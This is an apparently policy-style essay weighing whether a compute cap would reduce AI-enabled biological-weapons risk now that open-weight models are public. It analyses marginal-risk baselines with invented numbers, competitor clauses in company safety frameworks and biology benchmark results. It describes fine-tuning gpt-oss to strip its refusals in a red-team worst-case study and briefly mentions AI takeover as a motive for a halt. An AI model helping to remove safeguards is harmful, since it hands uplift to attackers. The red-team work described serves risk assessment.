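# Open-weight models and the marginal-uplift test for a compute cap against biological weapons

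## The objection that a cap comes too late

A compute cap is a ban on training any artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Its supporters want the ban to be international because a national ban would not stop developers elsewhere. One of their reasons for a cap is the fear that a future model could help someone make a biological weapon that they could not have made alone. The main objection to this argument is that a cap comes too late. Anyone can already download capable models that contain a great deal of biological knowledge, and nobody can take the copies back.

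### What a cap would count

An AI model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, as it processes data. The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run is its training compute. This is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are calculations with numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in one detailed draft treaty, would forbid any training run of more than a million billion billion operations.

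*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals for international agreements that had appeared since 2023. Most of them start from a compute threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, some proposals require developers to submit to audits, others allow only a joint international laboratory to train models, and some set a second, higher threshold above which nobody may train at all. Only this last kind of threshold is a compute cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the mechanism a cap would need, a "Compute Pause Button" that either restricts access to the necessary chips or controls the ways large data centres may configure and use them.

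A rule against the dangerous capability itself would be hard to apply before training, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. A developer can, however, calculate the compute of a training run in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, adds that outsiders such as cloud providers could check the figure without seeing the details of the model, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay under the cap will generally end up with a weaker model. Compute also roughly tracks capability, since researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and performance. Capability tests are less reliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a prompt can shift a model's score significantly, and that no one can list in advance every capability that might prove dangerous.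 Even a clear result can be hard to interpret, because a model that answers questions about biology cannot necessarily help a non-expert make a weapon.

Compute is still a crude measure. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold permits stronger models over time. Pistillo and colleagues warn that training compute does not precisely indicate how harmful a model may be, and both they and Heim recommend using thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny. A cap relies much more heavily on the same number, because it bans any model above the threshold without that scrutiny.

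### Biological weapons as one ground among several

Most cap proposals rest mainly on dangers other than biological weapons. The draft treaty with the 10²⁴ FLOP line appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues say that a halt is "primarily motivated" by misalignment and AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and become able to disempower humanity. They place novel biological weapons among the catastrophes that humanity could probably survive. They treat protection against misuse as an additional benefit that might persuade governments with no interest in the takeover argument.

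The objection therefore weakens only some arguments for a cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It finds that current general-purpose AI systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could cause loss of control. Someone who supports a cap for fear of losing control can therefore reply that the dangerous models have not been built yet, whatever people have already downloaded. This reply is much weaker for biological weapons, because the dangerous models may already be public.

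Compute rules have singled out biology before. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on their most powerful models. It provisionally set the training threshold at 10²⁶ operations for models in general and at 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe how they protected their models and share the results of adversarial testing, including any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use. Heim observed in April 2024 that no publicly known model had reached the general threshold, while one appeared to have reached the biological one.

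The order required reports but prohibited nothing, and the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order's lower threshold applied to models trained on biological sequences, which are specialised research tools, while the dispute over a cap mostly concerns general-purpose chat models. The specialised tools are hard to cover with a general cap. A ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP would permit a biological model that had just crossed the order's 10²³ line, and most such tools are already open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One survey that the report cites found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools.

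### Open weights, safeguards and uplift

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, so users can reach the model only through the developer's service, where the developer can watch what they do and refuse to serve them. An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published, which lets anyone download it, run it on their own hardware and modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed-weight models.

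Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that developers use to stop a model from helping with harm. On a closed service, the developer can apply all of them and tighten them after release. With an open-weight model, whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to filter or monitor its use, and there is no account to check. Refusals are trained into the weights, so they come with the copy, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove many safeguards from an open-weight model. Researchers continue to find ways around the safeguards on closed services too, but a developer who learns of a gap there can close it for all users.

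Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with a model's help than without it. A model can contain alarming information and still provide little uplift. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group access to a model and another group only, say, the internet, then comparing how well the two perform. For legal and safety reasons, they usually test people on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.

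The answer may depend on who receives the help. Novices have no laboratory training, so they might gain the most from a model that explains each difficulty as it arises. Trained people, such as working biologists, could use a model to save time or to deal with problems outside their speciality. States can employ their own experts, and outsiders know least about what a model would add for them because governments often classify the relevant data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records continuing debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or mainly makes skilled people more efficient.

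### The objection in five steps

Call the open-weight models that are public on the day a cap takes effect the released models. The objection then runs:

1. Released models already give help that matters for making biological weapons.
2. Nobody can recall these models, and their safeguards do not bind the people who run them.
3. A cap stops only models that nobody has trained yet.
4. Those future models would add little to the help already available.
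5. A cap therefore adds little protection against biological weapons.

Hardly anyone disputes that released models cannot be recalled. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for advanced open-weight models, says that nobody can recall or contain them. Some researchers are trying to make open-weight models resist tampering, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists among its priorities. If this work succeeds, it will make future releases safer, but it cannot change the copies people already have.

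A cap is a rule about training, so almost by definition it reaches only untrained models. Scher and colleagues intend their treaty to leave current AI applications in use. They also accept much of the reasoning behind the objection. They argue that the world needs to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards limits on training will not be enough and governments will also have to control the running of models, which would take more invasive measures. People who think a cap comes too late are in effect saying that the time to stop has already passed for biological weapons.

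Whether a cap comes too late depends on whether open-weight models already give help that matters, and the evidence can be read in more than one way. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with heightened safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds develop such weapons. It called the decision precautionary, and failing to rule out uplift is much weaker evidence than finding it. These models were also closed-weight, so the results apply to open-weight models only if their developers catch up in biology as they have in general ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI raises the overall risk, and some of the experts it cites stress obstacles that advice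 alone does not remove: getting equipment and regulated materials, and carrying out complex procedures.

The claim that future models would add little is harder still to check, because it is a forecast about models that do not exist yet. It also depends on the comparison, because marginal risk is the risk with a model or policy minus the risk under a stated baseline. A future model may add a great deal to what a person could do with textbooks and the internet, but much less to what they could do with the best model already on their own computer.

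The objection needs both of these disputed claims, and they are hard to reconcile. If released models give almost no practical help, a cap is not too late, since any model that does give such help is still to come. A sceptic can reply that no future model will help much either, but that is a different objection, that there is little danger to prevent. If released models help a great deal, AI has gone from no help to substantial help within a few years, and someone who expects the next models to add little has to explain why the gains should stop about now. Perhaps the remaining obstacles are physical ones that no advice can remove, or perhaps the released models already supply nearly all the advice that an attacker could use. Either explanation needs evidence beyond the evidence that current models are dangerous.

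The reply to this objection rests mostly on how earlier objections fared. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei writes that sceptics said in 2023 that all the necessary information was on Google, but by the end of that year models were clearly going beyond it for some steps. Sceptics then said that models could not help with the whole process. By mid-2025, he writes, measurements at Anthropic, the company he leads, suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thinks that models without safeguards are now close to being able to guide someone with a technical degree, though not one in biology, through the whole process. So far, he argues, people with the skill to cause a mass-casualty attack have rarely wanted to, and a sufficiently capable model would give that skill to people who have only the wish. Models well beyond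 today's might also help experts do worse things than any expert can do now. Amodei calls for safeguards, transparency rules and perhaps targeted legislation, not a compute cap, but a supporter of a cap can take his argument further. If each generation of models has added help that sceptics did not expect, the world must live with the danger from models already released but has no reason to accept more. That nobody can recall a released model then becomes a reason for the cap, because the next open-weight release will also be permanent and the only sure way to prevent it is to stop the model from being trained.

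## Marginal compared with what

The fourth step of the objection, that future models would add little to the help already available, is a claim about marginal risk, the difference that a model or policy makes compared with a baseline:

marginal risk = R(with) − R(baseline)

R can be any measure of risk, as long as both terms use the same one. The examples below use the chance that someone carries out a biological attack in a given year.

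Marginal here means additional, not small, as it often does in everyday English. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They judged that open-weight image models add considerably to the risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people can adapt the models to depict a particular person and non-experts can then use the adapted versions. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers have used such tools for years and defenders can use them too.

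### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor and colleagues took their method from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. Their analysis of a possible misuse has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would misuse the model. For biological weapons, a novice and a state programme would need separate analyses.
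2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the existing risk despite those defences. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing at this step.
5. Work out how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, for instance by improving existing defences or by using AI to build new ones.
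6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as forecasts of how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. Gopal and colleagues' 2023 study of biological risk dealt at least partly with the threat and with existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues marked the other four steps as absent: the existing risk, the evidence of marginal risk, the ease of defence, and the uncertainties and assumptions. The study had found that open-weight models could produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause pandemics. The same information was already on the internet, so the finding did not show how much the models had added.

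Kapoor and colleagues wrote that a study with these gaps may be sound but does not on its own demonstrate an increase in risk. Nor does it demonstrate that there is no increase. They also cited two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those studies tested models that developers have long since surpassed. Kapoor and colleagues made a more durable point when they remarked that access to information may not be a major barrier in the first place. If it is not, even a well-informed model might add little.

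Kapoor and colleagues list several limits of their method. It gives no way to weigh the added risk of a release against its benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It can also show that several organisations need to act together without giving them a way to do so. They designed it mainly for decisions about releasing models openly, where the natural comparison is with the world as it is. But they allow for other baselines, including hypothetical ones, and judging a cap requires a hypothetical baseline.

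### Three baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines that people use for AI. An evaluator can compare a model with human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the same company's previous model or a competitor's model. In the dispute over a cap, the main choice is between three baselines.

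The pre-AI baseline is the risk in a world without modern AI models, where an attacker has only the internet and textbooks. OpenAI uses a version of it in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Under the framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) instead gives 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a baseline set in 2023 may already include some of the help it should exclude.

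The post-AI baseline is the risk in a world that already has the most risk-enabling models available. A developer who uses it asks what one more model would change. According to Williams and colleagues, Microsoft's February 2025 safety framework uses this baseline, since its assessment is based on the help a model provides beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models.

The no-cap baseline is the risk over the coming years if training continues without a cap. Unlike the other two baselines, it is a forecast, which includes models that do not exist yet and whatever defences governments and companies would have built by the time those models arrive.

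People can agree on using marginal risk and still disagree about the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that evaluators should judge the marginal risk of openness relative to existing alternatives "such as closed models or other technologies". Closed models belong to a post-AI baseline, while "other technologies" could mean a search engine, which belongs to a pre-AI one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were also inconsistent about which baseline they meant, and recommended that developers state their choice.

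### How small increases add up

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that choice. Before modern AI, the yearly risk of an attack is 0.1%. Developers then release five models, one after another, each raising the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points. A regulator tolerates an increase of up to 0.3 points.

| Model | Yearly risk after its release | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the pre-AI baseline |
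|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | – | – |
| First | 0.3% | 0.2 points: passes | 0.2 points: passes |
| Second | 0.5% | 0.2 points: passes | 0.4 points: fails |
| Third | 0.7% | 0.2 points: passes | 0.6 points: fails |
| Fourth | 0.9% | 0.2 points: passes | 0.8 points: fails |
| Fifth | 1.1% | 0.2 points: passes | 1.0 points: fails |

If the regulator compares each model with the one before it, all five pass and the yearly risk rises elevenfold to 1.1%. If the regulator compares each model with the pre-AI baseline instead, the second model fails. Refusing that model, and every later one that did as badly, would hold the risk at 0.3%.

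The first method also rewards small steps. A model that adds 0.4 points fails the test, but its developer could release the same capability through two successive models that add 0.2 points each. The models could also come from different developers, each of which could say that it contributed very little. Nobody can measure the risk of a biological attack to a fraction of a point, so some of these increases might go unnoticed.

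*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* mainly warns that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model may look safe when judged by the risk it adds, while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has raised the same concern under the name "risk creep".

Some supporters of open release give the same warning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They endorse the marginal test and argue that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. But Tse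 and colleagues add, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a substantial one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. They want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

The baseline moves in Tse and colleagues' own scheme, which matches precautions to the gap between an open-weight model and the best closed-weight models. A release that exceeds the closed frontier gets the most intensive testing, one at the same level gets standard testing, and one well below it gets a lighter check. As the frontier advances, a model with a given level of capability can end up with less testing, even though it is just as useful to an attacker. The closed-weight models also have safeguards, so an attacker may not be able to get from them what an open-weight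 model would provide. The scheme partly guards against this with fixed "red lines", including some for biological threats, which would suspend a release however far the frontier had advanced.

### What a cap prevents

A developer deciding on one release needs to know what that release would change. A cap stops a whole series of models, so its protection is the difference between two futures:

protection from a cap = R(no cap, over time) − R(cap, over time)

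Both futures contain the released models, because nobody can recall them.

Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that one model appears each year and a cap takes effect just after the second. The yearly risk is then 0.5%, and we assume for now that it stays there. Without the cap, it would be 0.7%, 0.9% and 1.1% over the next three years, so the gap between the two futures would grow from 0.2 points to 0.4 and then 0.6. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack over the three years is about 2.7% without the cap and 1.5% with it, a reduction of about 1.2 points.

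Comparing the next model with today's best open-weight model gives a much smaller figure. If attackers always use the strongest model they can get, blocking only the third model lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points for only one year, because the fourth model then brings it to 0.9%. The cap does better because it also blocks later models, a benefit that an assessment of the third model would leave out.

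The pre-AI baseline has the opposite fault of overstating the cap's benefit. By the third year without a cap, the yearly risk is 1.0 point above its pre-AI level. The cap would prevent only 0.6 points of that increase, because the other 0.4 come from the two models that people had already downloaded.

The danger from models already released is the same in both futures, so it cancels out of this formula, even though much of the argument that a cap comes too late rests on it. If the yearly risk had been 5% when the cap took effect, and the next three models had still added 0.2 points each, the yearly gaps would have been the same. The existing danger matters only as evidence of how much further the risk could rise. To show that a cap would achieve little, an objector has to show that risk would barely rise from here without one. If the next three models added only 0.02 points each, the cap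 would remove about 0.12 points of risk over the three years, a tenth of the earlier figure, and the objection would be largely right.

Risk could also rise under the cap. Better algorithms would let developers train stronger models with the permitted computation, and a developer could publish the weights of a closed-weight model it had trained before the cap. If these two routes raised the yearly risk under the cap by 0.1 points each year, the gaps would shrink to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points, and the cap would provide half as much protection as it would if that risk stayed flat.

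If a defence such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders halved the risk both with and without the cap, it would also halve the risk that the cap prevents, although the world would be safer either way. The cap's benefit also depends on how long it lasts. A ten-year cap would keep preventing risk each year, while one that governments lifted after two years might only delay the models it had stopped. Even that delay could be useful if governments used it to improve defences.

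This calculation covers only the risk of attack. A decision about a cap would also have to count the losses it would cause, including the research and defensive tools that stronger models might have made possible. Kapoor and colleagues likewise caution against judging a single release by its marginal risk alone.

### When a competitor's model becomes the baseline

Several AI companies' safety rules include a comparison with other developers' models. Some of these clauses allow a company to relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues examined the thirteen frameworks that companies and laboratories had published by October 2025 and found that at least six made such a comparison, explicitly or implicitly.

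| Company and date of text | What the company compares with | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires, under conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer that has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards, but must then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
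| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | A model counts as critical only if the threat would not occur without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Microsoft considers the help a model gives beyond these |
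| Amazon, February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search | Amazon looks for material help in excess of these |

Amazon's wording could refer to a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, depending on whether "existing tools" include other models. Meta's is the strictest counterfactual test in the table, and it gives an odd result when two models could each enable the same attack. The attack would still occur if either one were missing, so neither would count as critical. Only the first developer to build such a model would cross the line. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

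OpenAI's document contains both baselines. It measures a model's biological capability against the tools of 2021, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it rigorously confirms that the competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The last condition is easy to meet when the competitor's model is open-weight, because anyone who downloads it can run it without monitoring.

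The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has since begun to revise the document, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the Astra model. The condition about rigorous confirmation may be hard to meet under any wording. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and it now wants the industry to adopt shared ones.

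Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could carry out the comparison reliably. The company would first have to establish that the other model had crossed a capability threshold, which companies struggle to do even for their own models, as Anthropic's precautionary safeguards of 2025 showed. It would then have to judge the competitor's safeguards, some of which may be confidential. Finally, it would have to show that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk roughly unchanged.

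That last judgement rests on assumptions about attackers. Williams and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon. For the total risk to stay the same, the terrorist must know that the riskier model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They call the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. A terrorist might use the best-known model, and if its developer has just relaxed its safeguards, the attempt becomes more likely to succeed.

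The claim that future models would add little relies on the same assumptions. A new open-weight model with no more biological knowledge than existing ones could still increase the risk if it were better known, easier to run or useful in combination with them. Tse and colleagues observe that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. An equally capable model that ran on an ordinary computer would therefore reach many more people. A cap might not stop that model, though, because small models can also take less computation to train.

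Competitor clauses also matter to a cap because if one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, others may lower theirs. Williams and colleagues say this could happen suddenly, in a race to the bottom where the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone, or slowly, as each company makes a small concession that seems reasonable. Either way, the release raises total risk by more than the model's own uplift. An assessment of that model alone would leave out the additional risk, but the no-cap path has to include it.

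Regulators have not settled whether such comparisons are acceptable. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let a company make a comparison with open models when it decides how securely to guard its own. It is less clear whether a company may use the same reasoning for safeguards against misuse.

### Whether to use a baseline at all

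Some critics reject marginal risk as a standard for any technology that could kill large numbers of people. In other industries, a company normally can't justify endangering the public by pointing out that its rivals already do. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest precedent they find is in biological research, where people sometimes argue that one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if several already work on it. But those laboratories, unlike frontier AI companies, are strictly regulated.

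The comparison can also leave no one responsible. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without its mine. Each mine's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though the mines together caused the disease. Some courts hold every company liable in such cases.

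The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three developers each have an independent 50% chance of publishing a model that enables an attack. The chance that at least one does is 87.5%. With only two developers it would be 75%, so the third adds 12.5 points. Each of the three can make this calculation about itself, but their contributions add up to only 37.5 points, less than half of the 87.5 points that a rule stopping all three would remove.

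Dividing the total risk equally among the handful of frontier developers overstates what each one adds when the risks are large or linked, as they would be if all the developers used similar methods and made similar mistakes. In this example, an equal share would be about 29 points, more than twice what any one developer adds. Equal division works reasonably well when each developer's risk is small, because two of them are then unlikely to cause the same disaster. However, an extra developer may also intensify competition and so make the others less careful, which would raise the estimate of what it adds.

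So the critics have a weak argument if they claim that each developer's contribution must be large. Their better argument is that one developer's calculation takes everyone else's behaviour as given. Developers who reason this way may all go ahead with something that each would have given up if the others had too. An international cap is meant to change everyone's behaviour at once, so it makes little sense to treat other developers' behaviour as a fixed part of the baseline when deciding whether to adopt one.

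The first argument for using marginal risk is that judging a model only by the total danger in the world counts risk that would exist without it. Suppose the example of the five models included a sixth that was no more capable than the second. It would fail against the pre-AI baseline by the same 0.4 points, but a regulator who blocked it would give up any benefits it offered without protecting anyone, because attackers would already have a better model.

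Differences are also easier to estimate than totals. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for calculating the absolute risk of a biological attack. Uplift studies avoid this problem because they measure only a difference. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, use similar reasoning to assess the marginal risk of replacing an organisation's existing process with an AI system. Their method does not require the correct outcomes, which are often unavailable because they come too late or nobody can know them. European transport regulators have long required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one.

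Supporters of a cap need a baseline too. When they claim that a cap would protect people, they are making a marginal comparison with a world that has no cap. Critics have shown that a post-AI baseline is unsafe as the only test, because it never counts the risk that has already built up. A regulator could use the post-AI baseline to find out whether holding back a particular model would help anyone, and the pre-AI baseline to track the total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends something close to the second part, that developers should prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. But no developer can do that alone, because the total depends on what all of them release.

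## What released open-weight models know about biology

The objection to a cap begins with the claim that released models already give meaningful help with making biological weapons. This can be true only if the models contain the relevant knowledge and people can act on their output. Laboratory trials are needed to find out whether people can act on it. Written tests are enough to measure the models' knowledge, and researchers can run them on every new model.

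### What the tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 difficult multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from new biotechnology, made the test. A question may have more than one correct answer, and the test-taker must select all of them.

In this format, a question with five possible answers has 32 combinations, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time if only the exact combination counts. The OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the average score of human experts as 22%, which is much better than chance but still means they get most questions wrong.

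A score of 40% would be poor on most exams, but on the VCT it is almost twice the expert average. A model with that score would be better than a typical expert at working out, on paper, why an experiment had failed. Scientists learn much of this troubleshooting knowledge from colleagues and years of lab work, so a novice would struggle to find it with a search engine. But the model would still get three in five answers wrong, and a novice would have trouble telling which ones to trust.

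Developers use the VCT alongside other tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists it among Anthropic's biology tests, with longer virology tasks and part of LAB-Bench, a set of questions on the skills that biological research requires. OpenAI's study of its open-weight gpt-oss models relied on four more:

- ProtocolQA, originally part of LAB-Bench, contains written laboratory procedures with mistakes in them. The model has to identify the mistake in a short answer.
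- TroubleshootingBench has the same purpose but uses procedures that scientists with PhDs had carried out themselves and that nobody can find online. OpenAI kept 52 of the more than 100 procedures it received, with three questions on each.
- The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things that scientists know but seldom write down. Finding an answer may require knowing people in the field.
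- Gryphon Free Response has long-answer questions about creating a biological threat. Another AI model marks the answers against a detailed key.

Most of these questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. gpt-oss refused often on only one of the four tests, Gryphon Free Response. TroubleshootingBench has an advantage over the public tests because a model cannot have memorised its procedures in training or look them up during the test.

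"Expert level" means something different on each test. On the tacit knowledge test it is 80%, the share of questions on which the experts' most popular answer was correct. A group's most popular answer is usually better than one member's, so few individual experts would score that high. On ProtocolQA it is 54%, the 80th percentile of expert scores. On Gryphon Free Response it is about 20%, a figure Wallace and colleagues call approximate. On TroubleshootingBench, twelve experts answered one question about each procedure, and OpenAI again used the 80th percentile. A model can therefore be "above experts" on one test and "below experts" on another partly because the researchers chose a harder comparison for the second.

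### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before recent open-weight releases, developers had estimated possible harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker could modify. They asked how capable such an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and whether the modified model would offer more than people could already get from other models.

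OpenAI imagined an attacker who understood machine learning, could collect specialised data and had millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build an equally good model from scratch. Zhang (2026) complains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers routinely leave such assumptions unstated, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI did state its assumptions, which describe a well-funded group rather than a lone novice. A novice could still benefit, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a group that has modified an open-weight model can pass the altered copy to many users.

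To simulate an attacker, OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to stop refusing requests and to answer biology questions as well as possible using web browsing. Wallace and colleagues then compared this version with three leading Chinese open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological capability. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a rough upper limit on what an attacker might get from the public service by evading its safeguards.

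| Test | Expert baseline | Further-trained gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Within noise of all three | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of twelve experts | Significantly above all three | Lower |
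| Average of four SecureBio tests | 22% on the VCT; none given for the others | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | Similar |

The SecureBio tests in the last row are the VCT and three others. One covers the knowledge needed to work with certain pathogens, one covers the basic methods of molecular biology, and one has 70 questions on topics that only a handful of specialists understand. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

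The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the expert baseline. The improvement on the biology tests came partly from greater ability and partly from the end of the refusals. A low score can therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, and further training may remove those refusals from an open-weight model.

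The models were weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Even with training aimed at this skill, gpt-oss stayed below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA. It must also have fallen below the baseline on TroubleshootingBench, where o3 did better than gpt-oss but still did not reach it. This weakness matters because someone without training is likely to make mistakes and need help finding them. It may be less serious than it looks, though, because the baseline on both tests was an expert in the top fifth.

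Zhang reports that the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of the expert estimate on the tacit knowledge test. Zhang also puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points below o3, whereas Wallace and colleagues put the further-trained model one point above o3. The two figures may describe different versions of gpt-oss. The disagreement hardly matters, because the confidence intervals on some of OpenAI's tests were several points wide.

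Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier. In the fairest comparison, which excluded browsing, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well on most tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The baseline for this conclusion already includes other AI models, so the conclusion does not show that gpt-oss adds little to a textbook and a search engine. The release of gpt-oss made little difference because much of the same knowledge was already public. The conclusion is therefore more useful to the objection to a cap as evidence about those other models.

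OpenAI had tried to leave some of this knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering hazardous material from the training data and roughly halving the amount it used from several biology-related collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Once both models had stopped refusing, they scored about the same on biology. The models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data, but it suggests that a developer can cut a good deal of biology from the training data and still release a model with a lot of biological knowledge.

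### How far the comparison can be trusted

The study's main weakness is that only gpt-oss received the extra training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what the other open-weight models could do in an attacker's hands. They tried to correct for part of this by testing a web-search product that appeared to use DeepSeek R1.

The unequal treatment strengthens OpenAI's main conclusion, because with the same training the rival models would probably have scored higher and gpt-oss would have added even less. It also means that the table understates how much biological capability was already public in August 2025, so its figures for the rival models are a minimum.

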